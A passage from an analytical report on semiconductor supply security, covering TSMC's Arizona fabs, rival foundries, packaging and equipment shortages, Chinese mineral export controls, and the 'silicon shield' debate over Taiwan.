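| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Installing machines, production due in the third quarter of 2027 | The same |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and A16, the generation after it | Production due by the end of the decade | The same |
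| Intel, Arizona | 18A, a 2 nm-class process | Chips on sale since early 2026 | Some of the dies in its PC processors |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2 nm | Chips on sale since early 2026 | Very little |
| Samsung, Texas | 2 nm | Has an order from Tesla | Very little |
| Rapidus, Japan | 2 nm | Prototypes since 2025, production planned for 2027 | Very little |

TSMC's first Arizona fab works well. TSMC says the fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab also contributes to profits. The extra cost of having a second source is modest. Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost her company between 5 and 20 percent more than chips from Taiwan.

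The Arizona fab is small, though. Apple says it will make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, which would take about 17,000 wafers a month if each wafer yields 500 working phone-sized chips. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) puts TSMC's target in Taiwan at 165,000 wafers a month for its 3 nm process alone.

TSMC's Arizona fabs are also behind its fabs in Taiwan. It began 3 nm production in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before its second Arizona fab will start. Chen reports that machines should begin arriving at the third fab in September 2027. If that fab takes as long to start up as the second, it could be making 2 nm chips in the second half of 2028, well before the official deadline. By then, TSMC will be starting on A14, its next generation, in Taiwan.

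Packaging is the bigger weakness. A fab in Phoenix can make the processor dies for an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but TSMC packages most of these dies with their memory in Taiwan. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that TSMC had only begun early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant by April 2026. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to open one nearby in 2028. If Taiwan were cut off before then, Arizona could keep producing wafers, but few plants outside Taiwan could turn them into AI processors.

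Intel and Samsung depend on Taiwan much less. Both had 2 nm-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before any product with a TSMC 2 nm chip went on sale, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Reaching the market first is weak evidence of high volume or low cost. Intel's finance chief said in October 2025 that 18A yields were good enough to supply customers but not yet to earn normal margins, and Samsung does not publish its yields. Intel develops its processes in Oregon and has advanced packaging plants in New Mexico and Malaysia, but it buys some of the dies in its newest laptop processors from TSMC.

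Samsung is the only company that makes advanced processors and HBM and also packages them together, so it comes closest to having an AI chip supply chain that doesn't depend on Taiwan. Its main problem is scale, as its foundry revenue is about a twelfth of TSMC's. Tesla's $16.5 billion order for Samsung's Texas fab, signed in 2025, should help, but one customer's chips will not replace Nvidia's.

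Rapidus, which the Japanese government and several large Japanese companies set up in 2022, licenses its process from IBM. Rapidus has never made chips in volume, and going straight to 2 nm is risky. Even if it succeeds, its first fab will be small.

### The shortage of chips and machines

The allies have almost no spare capacity to replace production lost in an accident. TSMC used about 70 percent of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025. By the end of that year, it was running the lines at or above their planned limit, partly by delaying maintenance, CNAS reports. Customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028, and its fourth Arizona fab was fully booked before construction started. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could supply.

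The shortage arose partly because TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. Memory makers had good reason to be cautious, because repeated gluts have cut their industry from more than 20 significant companies in the 1990s to three. They cannot catch up quickly, and high-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Prices of some kinds of memory rose by more than 600 percent in 2025. SK Hynix's chief executive thinks the shortage could last until 2030.

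Chipmaking machines are also scarce. ASML plans to increase capacity by 30 percent for 2027, and perhaps by as much again in 2028, but says this will not fully meet demand (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*).

That statement weakens the commercial case for selling to China. If ASML makes 169 immersion machines in 2027 and China buys 55, 114 remain for everyone else. Ending the Chinese sales would leave other buyers nearly 50% more machines. Nvidia has already faced a similar choice with chips. In March 2026, after uncertainty over the rules had stalled sales of its H200 to China, it moved that chip's TSMC capacity to its new Rubin processors, for which American companies had placed firm orders.

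However, machines are harder to redirect than wafers. CNAS says a main reason supply cannot catch up is that clean rooms take years to build, and a chipmaker without a clean room has nowhere to put an extra immersion machine. ASML also didn't distinguish between types of machine in its warning, so the worst shortage may be in EUV machines, which China cannot buy anyway. And a ban could outlast the shortage, leaving ASML without its Chinese customers if AI spending fell.

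### China's hold on minerals and ordinary chips

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths and nearly all of its gallium, and it produces most of the world's germanium. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of all three, largely in response to American controls and tariffs. It later paused some of the restrictions.

| Introduced | Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
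|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, and for foreign goods made with Chinese ones | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

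The January dates come from Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In November, Beijing extended both suspensions by only two months, so they expire at about the same time as the trade truce with Washington. The last measure resembles the American Foreign Direct Product Rule.

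These controls have raised prices and sent trade through other countries. The price of germanium in Europe roughly doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. After China banned antimony sales to the United States, American imports of the metal from Thailand and Mexico jumped, although neither country mines much of it. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cost the American economy $3.4 billion. Bean and Kuehn's estimate of the cost of losing TSMC's Taiwanese output is more than 400 times as large.

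Advanced processors contain little gallium or germanium. Gallium goes mostly into radio chips, power chips and lasers. Fabs do use germanium in thin layers of advanced transistors, but in tiny amounts. If those layers add up to 100 nm of material that is 30 percent germanium, a 300-millimetre wafer holds about 11 milligrams of it. At $5,000 a kilogram, the germanium for each wafer would cost $5 to $6 even if the process wasted 99 percent of it. Each wafer sells for many thousands of dollars, so a fab would pay far more for germanium to keep running.

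Rare earths could do more harm. One of the seven still under licence is yttrium, which is used in coatings that protect the inside of etching machines from the gases they use. Its price in Europe rose more than tenfold during 2025. The coated parts wear out, so a long cut-off could slow existing fabs. A shortage of rare-earth magnets would mainly delay new machines, a problem while ASML is trying to expand, but machines already in fabs would keep working. Carmakers had to stop some production lines in 2025 because they lacked Chinese magnets, but no leading-edge fab is known to have stopped for lack of a Chinese mineral.

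Chipmakers also adapted to earlier supply shocks. Two Ukrainian companies made more than half of the purified neon used in chipmaking before Russia invaded in 2022, but TSMC and SK Hynix found other suppliers. Allies can interrupt supply too. In 2019, Japan restricted sales of vital chip chemicals to South Korea, which disrupted Korean companies and pushed them to develop their own sources.

Older-generation chips may give China more leverage. According to the OECD, China has capacity for 4.23 million wafers a month of older processors, compared with 2.48 million in Taiwan and 1.24 million in Japan, and it plans to add three times as much capacity as Japan and Germany together. An AI server cannot ship without the dozens of simple chips that manage its power and cooling. In 2021, shortages of chips priced at a few dollars each cost carmakers an estimated $210 billion in sales.

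Chinese retaliation could raise the cost of leading-edge chips and delay the servers that use them, but it would probably not stop production at fabs with reasonable stocks. The risk would grow if Beijing cut off several inputs at once and also stopped other countries from re-exporting them. Beijing's suspended October 2025 rules would give it some power to do that if it reinstated them.

### Whether dependence on Taiwan deters an attack

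People in Taiwan often call their chip industry a "silicon shield". The idea is that China will not attack a supplier it needs, and that the United States will defend one it cannot do without.

Critics say export controls weaken the first half. A country that Washington has cut off from TSMC's best chips has much less to lose from a war that destroys the fabs than one that can still buy those chips, and it may even gain relative to its rival. If Taiwan stopped producing, Nvidia's output, now far larger than Huawei's, would fall close to zero within months, while SMIC could continue to supply Huawei. The United States would keep the processors it already had, but China could start to catch up. Denying China immersion machines might make war more tempting by making it harder for China to catch up in peacetime.

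The argument that Taiwan's fabs give China a reason to invade is weaker than it looks. Sherry Hsiao points out in a Council on Foreign Relations article that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before AI mattered, and wants it whatever the island's economic value. Chinese regulators have considered barring companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. A government that planned to seize the fabs, or thought it needed them, would be unlikely to cut its own companies off from them. War would also hurt SMIC, because Japan would probably stop sending it photoresist and the Netherlands would stop servicing its machines.

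China's dependence on Taiwanese chips gives it a reason not to attack Taiwan, and controls on chipmaking machines affect that dependence differently from controls on chips. If the allies denied China the machines but sold it the chips, as Khan proposed in 2021, China would depend on Taiwan more. Refusing both means China would lose less if a war stopped Taiwan's production. But the limits on chips came first and account for most of the drop in dependence, so a ban on immersion lithography machines would probably change Beijing's calculations about Taiwan very little.

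Every fab that TSMC builds in Arizona makes a war over Taiwan less disastrous for the United States, and some Taiwanese worry that it also makes American help less certain. That worry is premature, because TSMC is still building most of its new plants in Taiwan. Fan (2026) reports in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* that David Feith, a former White House official, argued in Taipei that nothing could replace Taiwan's role in AI for the foreseeable future. He was more concerned about underinvestment in Taiwan's defence, which protects the island better than chips do.

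### What would make supply more secure

Advanced packaging outside Taiwan would bring the quickest improvement, because it would let the allies finish the dies already made in Arizona. A packaging plant is also cheaper and quicker to build than a leading-edge fab. After that, the most useful step would be for Nvidia or another big designer to keep a version of one AI processor ready for production at Samsung or Intel. Doing so would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and might never pay for itself, so governments may have to share the cost.

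Stockpiles would help with shorter interruptions. Chipmakers could hold a year's supply of germanium and yttrium at very little cost, and Taiwan could store more natural gas so that a blockade would take longer to work. Spare fab capacity would be the best protection against an accident, but no company will leave a $20 billion fab partly idle while customers are waiting.

TSMC also needs to be able to develop new manufacturing processes outside Taiwan. If its engineers in Taiwan could no longer work, the American fabs could keep producing the chips they already make, but each new generation would be late. TSMC says its plans for Arizona include a research centre.

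Share of wafer capacity, the usual measure of progress, can mislead because the American share could reach 28 percent while every AI processor still went to Taiwan for packaging. A better measure would be the number of AI processors the allies could finish each month if Taiwan were cut off, counting dies, memory and packaging. That number is very small in late 2026 but should start to rise when the Arizona packaging plants open. The delay between a new process starting production in Taiwan and in Arizona would show whether the improvement was likely to last. The delay will be nearly five years for 3 nm, and would be about three years for 2 nm if TSMC started production in Arizona in 2028.
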